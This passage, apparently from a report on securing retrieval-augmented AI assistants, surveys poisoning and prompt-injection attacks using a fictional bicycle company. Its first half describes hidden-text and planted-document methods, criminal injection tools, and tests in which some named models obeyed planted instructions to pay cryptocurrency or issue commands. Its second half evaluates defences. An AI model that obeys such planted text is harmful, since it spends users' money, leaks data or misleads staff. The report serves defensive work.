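RIPRAG typically needs hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting a text and asking a question. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits could make this impractical and that the attempts might alert an operator. As with jamming by trial and error, a stranger couldn't do this to Velmarsh's assistant, and nightly indexing would slow an employee who tried. The method is better suited to a public chatbot that quickly picks up new webpages, or to a copy of the target system on the attacker's own computer.

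### Keyword search, reranking and other settings

Developers choose many settings when they build a RAG system, and some of these choices might stop an attack by accident. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) tested whether this happens in complete systems, from splitting the documents to writing the answer. They based the systems on three popular toolkits, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack. Their attacker knew a question that somebody might ask, but not its exact wording or the system's settings.

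The default system cut documents into chunks of 1,000 characters with an overlap of 200, used MiniLM to retrieve six chunks, and passed them to Llama 3 8B. De Stefano and colleagues varied ten settings. They tried keyword search, both alone and combined with embeddings, three rerankers, and between 1 and 12 retrieved chunks. They also changed the language model and the way it received the chunks, for instance by having it answer from each chunk separately and combine the results.

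Most attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting ambiguous answers, which gave both the false answer and the correct one. The lower figure better measures deception, because a user who sees both answers may notice the problem. Many of the attacks came from research on search rankings, but De Stefano and colleagues found that a higher ranking often didn't change the answer. Planting two or more ordinary documents with the false information worked about as well as planting one that software had tuned to rank highly.

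No setting offered much protection, and the combination that stopped the most attacks also severely damaged the system's ability to answer ordinary questions. Keyword search and reranking both look for text that is relevant to the question, and neither checks whether the text is true. A planted text that repeats the question contains all of its keywords, and a reranker is likely to score it as relevant. Keyword search should be more useful against GASLITE's generated tokens, which the software chooses for their effect on one embedding model.

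Attacks worked less well when the database contained several genuine documents with the same correct information. Some internal databases could therefore be more exposed than a public encyclopaedia. Velmarsh's battery limits probably appear in the manual, on the product page and in old support emails, but its policy on second owners might be in only one document.

### When other people are promoting competing answers

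An attacker who targets commercial questions may have to compete with businesses that want their own products to appear. To test this, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added 200 passages about real competitors to MS-MARCO, which already contained many such passages. They wrote 150 questions that a buyer might ask and used half of them to prepare ten GASLITE passages.

On the other half, the invented phone appeared in the top ten for 76% of questions, about as often as the iPhone. Ten copies of the same advertisement without the generated text never appeared. The invented phone hardly displaced the established brands. The iPhone's rate fell from 77.5% to 75%, and the Google Pixel's from 68.8% to 65%.

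None of the competitors in this test used GASLITE. If every manufacturer did, they couldn't all fill the top ten results, and each would probably gain less. This competition wouldn't necessarily protect users, because two sellers could still fill the top results with contradictory false claims, leaving no room for genuine reviews.

### How current models respond to planted instructions

Newer models tend to resist planted instructions better than those in the early studies, but some resist them much better than others. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a test by the security company Zscaler, which had found a live website offering a fake Python library. Text hidden off-screen contained instructions for an AI agent to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency.

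Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools in a sealed test environment and ran it with 26 models. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. SC Media doesn't give the number of attempts per model, so a model that didn't pay might do so on another try. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also issued planted commands most often in LogJack, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied one.

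These tests cover particular instructions and tools, so an operator can't assume that a model that refused to pay a stranger in cryptocurrency would also refuse to add a misleading comment to a support ticket.

### False claims that contain no instruction

A model that resists every planted instruction can still repeat false information. De Stefano and colleagues give the example of Alice, who uses Google's Gemini to search her Gmail. An attacker emails her to say that her contact Bob has a new address. When Alice later asks for Bob's address, Gemini gives her the one from the attacker's email. Training a model to ignore commands in documents wouldn't help, because the email contains no command and Gemini is answering from Alice's email, as she wanted.

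A planted instruction often looks out of place, as payment steps addressed to an AI agent would on a page about a code library. But if Bob really had changed his address, he could have sent the same sentence as the attacker. To tell the two emails apart, the model would need information from outside the sentence, such as the sender's email address or an older message from Bob. A connector that stores only plain text may discard this information.

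Developers can't solve the problem by training models to distrust documents in general, because companies use RAG partly so that new documents can override what a model learned in training. If a manufacturer lowers the temperature limit for a battery, Velmarsh's assistant should use the new manual's limit even though the old one appears in many other places. CorruptRAG exploits this by presenting the correct answer as outdated.

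Tests that count payments or commands don't measure whether a system repeats false claims from the pages it retrieves. The best evidence that recent products do this is the made-up hot-dog championship, which ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated in February 2026. That example involved a single claim on a subject that almost no other pages covered, so it doesn't show how often current products would repeat a falsehood about a well-documented subject.

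### Malicious text on live websites

The attacks on Copilot, Slack AI, Agentforce and Gemini described earlier were demonstrations by researchers. Prompt injections found on live websites are better evidence of malicious intent, because somebody other than a researcher may have put them there, but they don't show that an AI system followed them.

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten prompt injections that it had found outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that one contained complete steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal and another a command to delete files. A third was a request to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Help Net Security adds that one text on several sites looked like a test, possibly to find out which AI systems were vulnerable before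 a more serious attack. Neither article identifies a victim.

Zscaler checked whether anyone had paid the licence fee. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount requested on the website. According to SC Media, Zscaler also linked the attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar websites. Its research director suspects that the attacker asked for only a few dollars to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. A victim could also easily overlook such a small payment.

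### Injection tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 13 August 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. Its source is the email-security company Proofpoint, whose researchers had been reading closed criminal forums. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and webpages containing instructions for AI systems. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

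Proofpoint's samples of the tools' output include an email with white text on a white background and a calendar invitation whose body looks like a meeting agenda but includes instructions to upload data and then delete the instructions. Another method hides text in the description of an image in an online advertisement, so the owner of the page wouldn't have to write anything malicious. Researchers had already demonstrated much the same routes.

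Some of the samples look ineffective. In one PDF, the instruction is in a part of the file that an AI system might never process, and Proofpoint says it is debatable whether the method would work. Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email, but it calls the techniques "still experimental" and says that most reporting on prompt injection comes from research and speculation. The advertisements show that some criminals expect to find buyers, but Proofpoint reports no sales figures or victims.

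Forum discussions support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026), mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting AI systems to tools) rose by 67%. This figure combines three topics, so it doesn't show how much of the growth concerned prompt injection. Forum members may also never attempt the attacks they mention.

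### Why there are few confirmed losses

A sceptic can argue that planted text is mostly a problem in research because criminals have easier ways to make money. Proofpoint suggests that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. An ordinary phishing email doesn't depend on which assistant the victim uses or what they ask it. Bitsight's findings fit this view. The most common AI topic on the forums was how to get models to ignore their safety rules, which helps criminals use AI themselves.

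Criminals can also exploit interest in AI without attacking a model. Forum members discussed a campaign with about 7,600 fraudulent repositories on GitHub, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI systems. These were meant to get into public registries of AI tools and spread malware to people who installed them. The criminals needed write access to a public source, but didn't need to influence a language model's output.

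However, many successful attacks would leave no recognisable record. To confirm that a planted document changed an answer, an investigator needs the question, the answer and the text of the retrieved chunks as it was at the time. If Velmarsh keeps only the answer and a link to a forum page, the post's author can remove the evidence by editing the post. A rider who receives bad advice about charging may blame the battery, and an employee who reads "I don't know" has no reason to suspect an attack.

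This makes the low number of confirmed cases weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that hidden attacks are common. A company will probably notice a missing $5,000 or a deleted server, so the lack of reports is somewhat reassuring about those attacks. It is much less reassuring about slanted recommendations, wrong answers and refusals, which cause small losses to many people and are easy to mistake for ordinary errors.

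## What can an operator do about text it did not write?

An operator can act on outsiders' text before the software indexes it, when the system retrieves it, after the model has answered, or after something has gone wrong. Researchers have written little about the first of these. Xu and colleagues reviewed the literature on RAG security up to 30 April 2026 and found 64 papers mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker begins by planting content, but only four of the defence papers are about defending at that stage. Two of the four are about recording where texts came from, and two are about tracing a wrong answer back to the text that caused it.

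These counts measure research effort, and each paper counts only under its main contribution. The imbalance still matters to an operator because a defence that acts later usually has to recognise planted text by its appearance or its effect on the answer, and a well-written false statement looks much like a true one.

### Keeping text out of the index

The simplest control is to leave a feed out of the assistant. If Velmarsh's assistant can't read the web server's logs, text planted in them can't affect its answers unless it arrives another way, for example when an engineer pastes a log entry into staff chat. However, the assistant also can't use any of the useful information in the logs.

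An operator can also hold new text until somebody has read it. This suits manuals and policy pages, which change rarely, but not a support mailbox. Reading 300 new messages a day at one minute each would take five hours, and the assistant couldn't help with a message until somebody had read it. The reviewer also needs to know the subject, because a wrong temperature limit is harder to spot than an instruction to an AI system.

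A waiting period takes less work than a review. According to Carlini and colleagues, about 90% of the Wikipedia edits that volunteers reverted were undone within a day. A connector could therefore fetch a page, fetch it again 24 hours later, and index only the sentences that appear both times. Most of those bad edits would never reach the index, but legitimate corrections would arrive a day late. Waiting doesn't help if nobody moderates the site or notices the falsehood.

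An operator can strip hidden content so that the index stores only what a reviewer would see. The connector displays each page as a browser would and keeps only the visible text, whereas deleting the markup alone would keep the hidden words too. For email, it can index only the version that the recipient's mail program shows. It can also remove invisible characters, although some languages, such as Persian, use a few of them in ordinary spelling. Displaying every page takes more computing time than deleting markup, and a strict test for low-contrast text would discard some text that people can read. The method does not catch visible falsehoods, and a website can still show the connector a different page from the one it shows everyone else.

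### Recording who wrote each field

Field-level provenance means storing a separate label for each field in a record, so that the system can tell a customer's message from a colleague's note. For a message from Velmarsh's contact form, the label could hold the field's name, the route (public form), the writer (a customer, identity unverified) and the time. The software has to split records into chunks at field boundaries so that no chunk mixes text from two writers.

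With these labels, the search can include a condition that read permissions lack. Let W be the set of writers whose text the operator accepts for a given kind of question. When employee u asks such a question, the system searches only

D(u, W) = { d in D : u is in readers(d) and author(d) is in W }

For a question about warranty policy, W might contain only the staff who maintain the policy pages. The system then could not retrieve the false claim about second owners that a customer typed into the contact form, even though Priya has permission to read it. For a question about what one customer wrote last week, W would include that customer.

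After an attack, the labels also let an operator find everything else the same person wrote. The main difficulty is engineering, because many connectors discard this information. Labels fail when an attacker uses a stolen account, or when an employee copies a customer's claim into a staff note. They also fail if the software writes them into the text itself, where an outsider could type a fake one, so the index should store them separately.

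*Proof-Carrying Answers*, one of the defences that Xu and colleagues list, uses cryptography to tie each answer to the evidence behind it. This kind of record can show that a text is the one a particular source supplied, but not that the source was right.

### A separate index for outsiders' text

Some questions can't be answered without text that outsiders wrote. For example, a Velmarsh employee may want to know whether other riders have reported the same noise from a motor. The operator can put forum posts, reviews and customers' messages in a separate index, which the assistant searches only for these questions.

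The system should keep texts from the two indexes separate after retrieval, because putting them in one context would again combine planted instructions with confidential documents. A safer design gives outsiders' text to a model call that has no confidential text and no tools, and shows the result to the employee as a report of what riders say. In EchoLeak, the planted email could expose only what was in Copilot's context, so with this design it could have exposed little.

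Keeping outsiders' text separate from confidential text prevents the employee from getting answers that combine the two, such as a comparison of a courier's complaints with its contract. False claims in the outsiders' index can still mislead anyone who queries it. If the software passes the result to a second model call that includes confidential text, it may also pass along an instruction from an outsider.

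### CleanBase and clusters of similar texts

An operator who has already indexed outsiders' text can search the index for planted texts. Attackers often plant several texts for one question, all supporting the same false answer, and these tend to resemble each other more than ordinary documents do. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to find them.

CleanBase links each document to the ten others with the most similar embeddings. It then takes a sample of the links, computes the mean similarity μ and the standard deviation σ, and removes every link below the threshold

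τ = μ + 2.5σ

If the mean were 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.08, only links above 0.80 would remain. Finally, it deletes every document that belongs to a clique, a group of at least three documents that are all linked to each other.

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six collections, usually with five planted texts per question. It wrongly flagged 1.9% of the genuine documents on average. The table gives averages for the planted texts and for the share of target questions that produced the attacker's answer. The last two rows come from a separate test with Llama 2, in which the attacker knew about CleanBase and made the planted texts less alike.

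| Attack | Planted texts that CleanBase missed | Success without a defence | Success with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain instruction to give the false answer | 0% | 84.5% | 6.3% |
| GASLITE | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 34.2% | 58.3% | 29.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, reworded by a language model | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised to avoid similarity | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

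CleanBase barely reduced the success rate of the attacker in the last row, who knew every detail of the RAG system and of CleanBase. But the disguise weakened the attack even without a defence, lowering its success rate on Natural Questions from 90% to 60%.

CleanBase's results also depend on the embedding model it uses to compare documents. It missed 9.6% of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions with the model Jin and colleagues usually used, but 92.6% with ANCE, another common model. An operator would need to test its embedding model on planted examples before relying on it.

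With a false-alarm rate of 1.8% on Natural Questions, CleanBase deletes about 48,000 of 2.7 million genuine documents. Answers to ordinary questions hardly changed, and Jin and colleagues attribute this to other documents usually holding the same facts. They also wrote questions about documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. On Natural Questions, CleanBase had little effect on these either, but another detector had caused most of the false alarms, so the test is weak evidence about the documents that CleanBase itself deleted. On ArguAna, a much smaller collection of arguments, the system found the right document for 81% of these questions, down from 95%.

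A company's own files may contain many harmless clusters. Three customer reports of the same fault, or three emails that quote the same message, could form a clique. Holding flagged documents for an employee to check would be safer than deleting them, but would take more work.

CleanBase can't protect against one or two planted texts, because they are too few to form a clique, and Jin and colleagues confirmed that it gave no protection in that case. They point out that PoisonedRAG is also weaker with fewer texts. On FiQA, a collection about finance, cutting the number from five to two reduced its success rate from 42% to 29%. But other attacks need only one text, including CorruptRAG and the customer's attempt to get a free battery.

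### RobustRAG and majority votes

In an ordinary RAG prompt, one planted text can discredit all the others because the model reads them together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence, RobustRAG, that prevents this by splitting the retrieved texts into groups, often of one text each. It asks the model to answer the question from each group alone or to reply "I don't know", and software then combines the answers. A planted claim that all other sources are outdated can't affect the answers from other groups, because the model doesn't see the claim when it writes them.

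If the possible answers are fixed, as in a multiple-choice test, the software can count votes. Suppose Velmarsh's assistant retrieves five texts, and each planted text replaces the lowest-ranked genuine one. For the question about charging below freezing, the answer in the three highest-ranked genuine texts is no, and the next two don't address the question. For the question about second owners, only the highest-ranked genuine text contains the policy.

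| Question | Planted texts | Votes for the true answer | Votes for the false answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging below freezing | 1 | 3 | 1 | True |
| Charging below freezing | 2 | 3 | 2 | True |
| Charging below freezing | 3 | 2 | 3 | False |
| Warranty for second owners | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Warranty for second owners | 2 | 1 | 2 | False |

The third planted text in the battery example adds a false vote and pushes out a true one. The warranty question has only one honest source, so a single planted text is enough for a tie. If that source is in a folder Priya can't open, the planted text wins by one vote to none. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, noting that when useful honest texts don't outnumber malicious ones, even a person who had only those texts couldn't answer reliably.

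This limit will affect many real questions, since Zhang and colleagues found that usually fewer than three of the top five clean texts contained the answer. An operator with good provenance records could count one vote per writer instead of one per text. A forum member could then no longer get five votes by writing five texts from one account, but could still get them by opening five free accounts.

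Vote counts also make it possible to prove that an answer is safe. Let k be the number of texts retrieved and m the largest number of planted texts the operator wants to withstand. The k − m best genuine texts will always remain. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the most popular and second most popular answers among them, the result can't change as long as

v₁ − v₂ > m

For the battery question with m = 1, four genuine texts remain and the margin is 3 − 0 = 3, so no single planted text can change the answer, whatever it contains. For the warranty question the margin is 1, which isn't greater than 1, so there is no guarantee.

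Answers in free text are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps the keywords that appear often enough and has the model write a final answer from them, without the retrieved texts. To certify an answer, it works out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause it to keep, generates an answer from each set, and checks the worst one. Another version, for longer answers, adds up the probabilities that the separate model calls give to each next word.

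Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one malicious text among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Its certified accuracy, the share of questions it was guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the malicious text contained, was 38%. On a multiple-choice version, Xu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 69% to 71%. Questions without this guarantee may still be hard to attack. In trials with PoisonedRAG and planted instructions, RobustRAG reduced attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%. The guarantee covers only the number of planted texts the operator assumed, and the operator can't know the actual number.

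Xu and colleagues say RobustRAG is one of the few defences that researchers have evaluated against an attacker who knows how it works. Its main drawbacks are that it needs extra model calls and is less accurate on questions that need facts from two texts, since no single call includes both.

### TrustRAG and the model's own knowledge

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for cases in which planted texts outnumber honest ones. It first sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters by their embeddings and discards a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike. It also compares the wording, so that it doesn't discard honest texts that share a cluster with one planted text.

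Next, the model writes down what it learned about the question in training. It compares this with the remaining texts, sets aside those that conflict or are irrelevant, and decides whether its training or the retrieved texts give the more reliable answer.

Zhou and colleagues compared the defences on GPT-4o, with one PoisonedRAG text planted for each question.

| Defence | False answers, Natural Questions | False answers, HotpotQA | False answers, MS-MARCO | Correct answers without an attack, HotpotQA |
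|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 48% | 24% | 82% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 28% | 27% | 22% | 54% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 35% | 46% | 24% | 76% |
| TrustRAG, complete | 4% | 6% | 8% | 84% |

Like CleanBase, clustering does almost nothing against a single planted text. Nearly all of the protection comes from the comparison with the model's own knowledge. That comparison works well on these public questions, which are about facts that models often learn in training. GPT-4o answered 76% of the Natural Questions correctly with no retrieved text.

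GPT-4o can't have learned what Velmarsh pays for batteries or how it treats second owners unless the company published it, so it has nothing to compare the planted text with. TrustRAG could also lead a model to reject a true update that conflicts with its training. TrustRAG's results on public quizzes are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would protect an assistant that answers questions about company policy.

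In Zhou and colleagues' tests, TrustRAG made three model calls per question and took about twice as long as ordinary RAG. RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long as ordinary RAG, though an operator could run its calls in parallel. When Jin and colleagues tested TrustRAG, it reduced attack success to about 9% on average, but it also discarded relevant documents. On their questions about wrongly flagged documents, the system found the right document 64% of the time with TrustRAG and 94% without it.

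### FilterRAG and tightly packed words

Edemacu and colleagues built their filters on the dense vocabulary of planted texts. In FilterRAG, a small language model reads the question with one retrieved text and drafts an answer. The software then computes

density(d) = (occurrences in d of words related to the question or draft answer) / (number of different words in d)

It discards the text if the density is 0.2 or more. For example, a planted post with 40 different words, in which the related words occur 14 times, has a density of 0.35, so it is discarded. A manual page with 200 different words, in which the related words occur 24 times, has a density of 0.12 and is kept.

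With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, FilterRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 86% to 3%. The system answered 77% of the questions correctly, compared with 83% when the database contained no planted texts. With ML-FilterRAG, a second version that combines density with other measurements, it answered 80% correctly.

The threshold is a compromise between blocking attacks and keeping genuine texts. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 9% to 5%, but correct answers fell from 84% to 62% because the filter removed more genuine texts. Raising it to 0.3 let 20% of the attacks succeed.

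Edemacu and colleagues gave FilterRAG four texts per question, two planted and two genuine, and passed two to the model, so a working filter could always fill both places with genuine text. They tested only the PoisonedRAG attack, which was not designed to evade this filter. The filter could also flag a company's own FAQ, because a good entry repeats the question and answers it in a sentence or two. FilterRAG needs an extra call to the small model for every retrieved text.

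### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Operators can choose a language model trained to ignore instructions in documents. Jin and colleagues found that one such model, MetaSecAlign, reduced the success rate of a plain planted instruction from 84.5% to 30.7% on average. The success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG, an attack that mostly relies on false statements, fell only from 52.7% to 39.8%.

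Filters that look for instructions have a similar weakness. DataSentinel, which also missed most of the text planted in logs, missed 98% of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts. PromptGuard missed 36% of them and wrongly flagged 28% of the genuine documents. Other filters look for improbable strings of words, but Zhou and colleagues found that planted and genuine texts often scored alike. These filters are therefore more useful against the gibberish that some optimisation software produces than against fluent text.

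### Limiting what an answer can do

The software around the model can restrict what happens after the model answers. These controls apply to every answer and don't need to recognise planted text, so they work even against new attacks.

| Control | False answer | Refusal | Leakage | Unwanted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the assistant read-only tools | No effect | No effect | Closes routes that write to a record or send a message | Prevents changes through those tools |
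| Remove links and images from answers | No effect | No effect | Closes that route | No effect |
| Require an employee to confirm actions | No effect | No effect | Helps if sending data needs confirmation | Helps if the employee notices the problem |

A read-only assistant can't issue refunds or restart a server, so staff have to do that work. The restriction also has to cover web requests, because a tool that can fetch any address can leak stolen data by including it in the address. Removing links means employees have to copy addresses by hand. Partial blocking is risky, because the EchoLeak attack got past two such controls.

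Asking an employee to confirm an action works best for rare actions with serious consequences, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. If employees have to approve fifty routine steps a day, they will probably stop reading them. The confirmation screen should show the exact action and the text that prompted it, because an employee who sees only the assistant's summary is relying on a model that the attacker may have misled.

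A false answer gets past all of these controls because it doesn't need a tool, a link or special permission. Priya may believe it and send a customer a free battery herself. If the software shows the source, its writer and its date beside the answer, she might notice that the "policy" came from a contact form. But this gives her more to read, and it fails when she is too busy to check. A refusal is even harder to check because there may be no source to show, though the software could list the texts it retrieved.

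### Tracing a wrong answer

When somebody reports a wrong answer, the operator has to find the text that caused it. Checking every document would take too long and would wrongly flag many harmless ones. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that retrieves the texts most relevant to the reported question and identifies which of them caused the incorrect answer. It then retrieves again without those texts, so that lower-ranked ones move up, and repeats the check until none of the top-ranked texts is poisoned.

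The repetition matters because an attacker may have planted more texts than the system retrieves at once. If Velmarsh removed only the customer record that misled Priya, a second message from the same person could take its place the next day.

The method works only after someone reports a problem, and staff may not notice a false answer or a wrongful refusal. Tracing one question also won't necessarily find texts aimed at other questions. The operator needs stored questions, answers and retrieved chunks to do the tracing. These logs contain customers' words and confidential documents, so they need their own access limits and a deletion date.

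### What deletion has to cover

Before deleting anything, the operator should save a copy of the planted text where the assistant can't search it, or the evidence will disappear. Deletion then has to reach every place where the text or its effects may remain:

- The original source, or the connector may copy the text back that night. If the source is somebody else's website, the operator has to block the page instead.
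- Every chunk that contains part of the text, including overlapping ones.
- Keyword indexes and stored copies of earlier answers, which some systems reuse to save time.
- Summaries, tickets and reports in which the assistant or an employee repeated the claim. A search for the planted wording may miss these, so the operator also has to search for the claim itself.
- The assistant's memory, if it saves past conversations. In the memory attack by Dong and colleagues, the harmful records contained the agent's own reasoning.

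The operator should then ask the original question again, in several wordings, to check that the false answer is gone. The operator also has to contact the employees and customers who received it, which is possible only if the logs record who they were.

### Official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for software developers, ranks prompt injection first in the 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. It advises developers to separate external content and mark it clearly as untrusted, to give the model as few privileges as possible, and to require human approval for high-risk actions. An entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings covers RAG directly and recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, checking documents for hidden text before adding them, and auditing the database regularly.

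The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that existing defences don't fully protect against indirect prompt injection. It suggests that designers assume an attack is possible whenever a model reads untrusted sources. One option it gives is to use several models with different permissions.

David C of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre draws a similar conclusion from his comparison with SQL injection. He advises developers to reduce the damage an attack can do with ordinary software rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, a model processing an outsider's email shouldn't have access to privileged tools.

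MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists RAG poisoning as a separate technique. It also lists false RAG entries, in which an attacker writes part of a document to look like a separate search result. The model may treat the attacker's words as coming from a different source, which is another reason to keep provenance labels outside the document's text.

This guidance is most specific about instructions, permissions and actions. Its main advice on false claims is to use verified sources. Velmarsh can do that for its manuals, but a support mailbox has to accept messages from people the company can't verify.

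### A plan for Velmarsh Cycles

Velmarsh could first build a small curated index of its manuals, warranty terms and returns policy, and have the assistant answer policy questions only from that index. The warranty terms would have to be in a folder that support staff can open. The table gives a suitable control for each of the five feeds.

| Feed | Control | What Velmarsh gives up |
|---|---|---|
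| Webpages | An engineer approves each new version of a manufacturer's page. Forum posts and reviews go into a separate index after a week's wait. | Early warning from riders about a new fault, and forum tips in ordinary answers |
| Email | The assistant reads only the conversation that an employee has open, with no other company data or tools, and shows no links or images. | Searches across the whole mailbox, and answers that combine emails with internal documents |
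| Chat | The index includes staff channels and leaves out the one shared with the courier firm. | Delivery news from couriers, unless an employee opens the channel |
| Customer records | The index includes order data and staff notes. Customers' own words appear only when an employee asks about that customer, with a label. | Easy searches for similar complaints from other customers |
| Logs | Software replaces visitors' text with labels, as AIOpsShield does, and the assistant can't issue commands. | The exact text of a request, which an engineer has to look up in the original log, and automatic repairs |

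A company that sells bicycles can probably accept most of these losses. The search for similar complaints may be the hardest to give up, because it could reveal a dangerous battery fault. Velmarsh could restore it by adding customers' messages, with names removed, to the separate index of forum posts and reviews. An engineer would then read the original messages before acting on a pattern. A competitor could still invent complaints, but the engineer could check them against order numbers and returned batteries.

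The plan does less about text that employees write. After a phone call, someone in support may write "warranty covers second owner" in a staff note when the caller only claimed this. The index would correctly record the note as written by staff. Limiting policy answers to the curated index keeps the note out of the answer to Priya's next warranty question, but the note could still mislead her when she asks about that customer's case.
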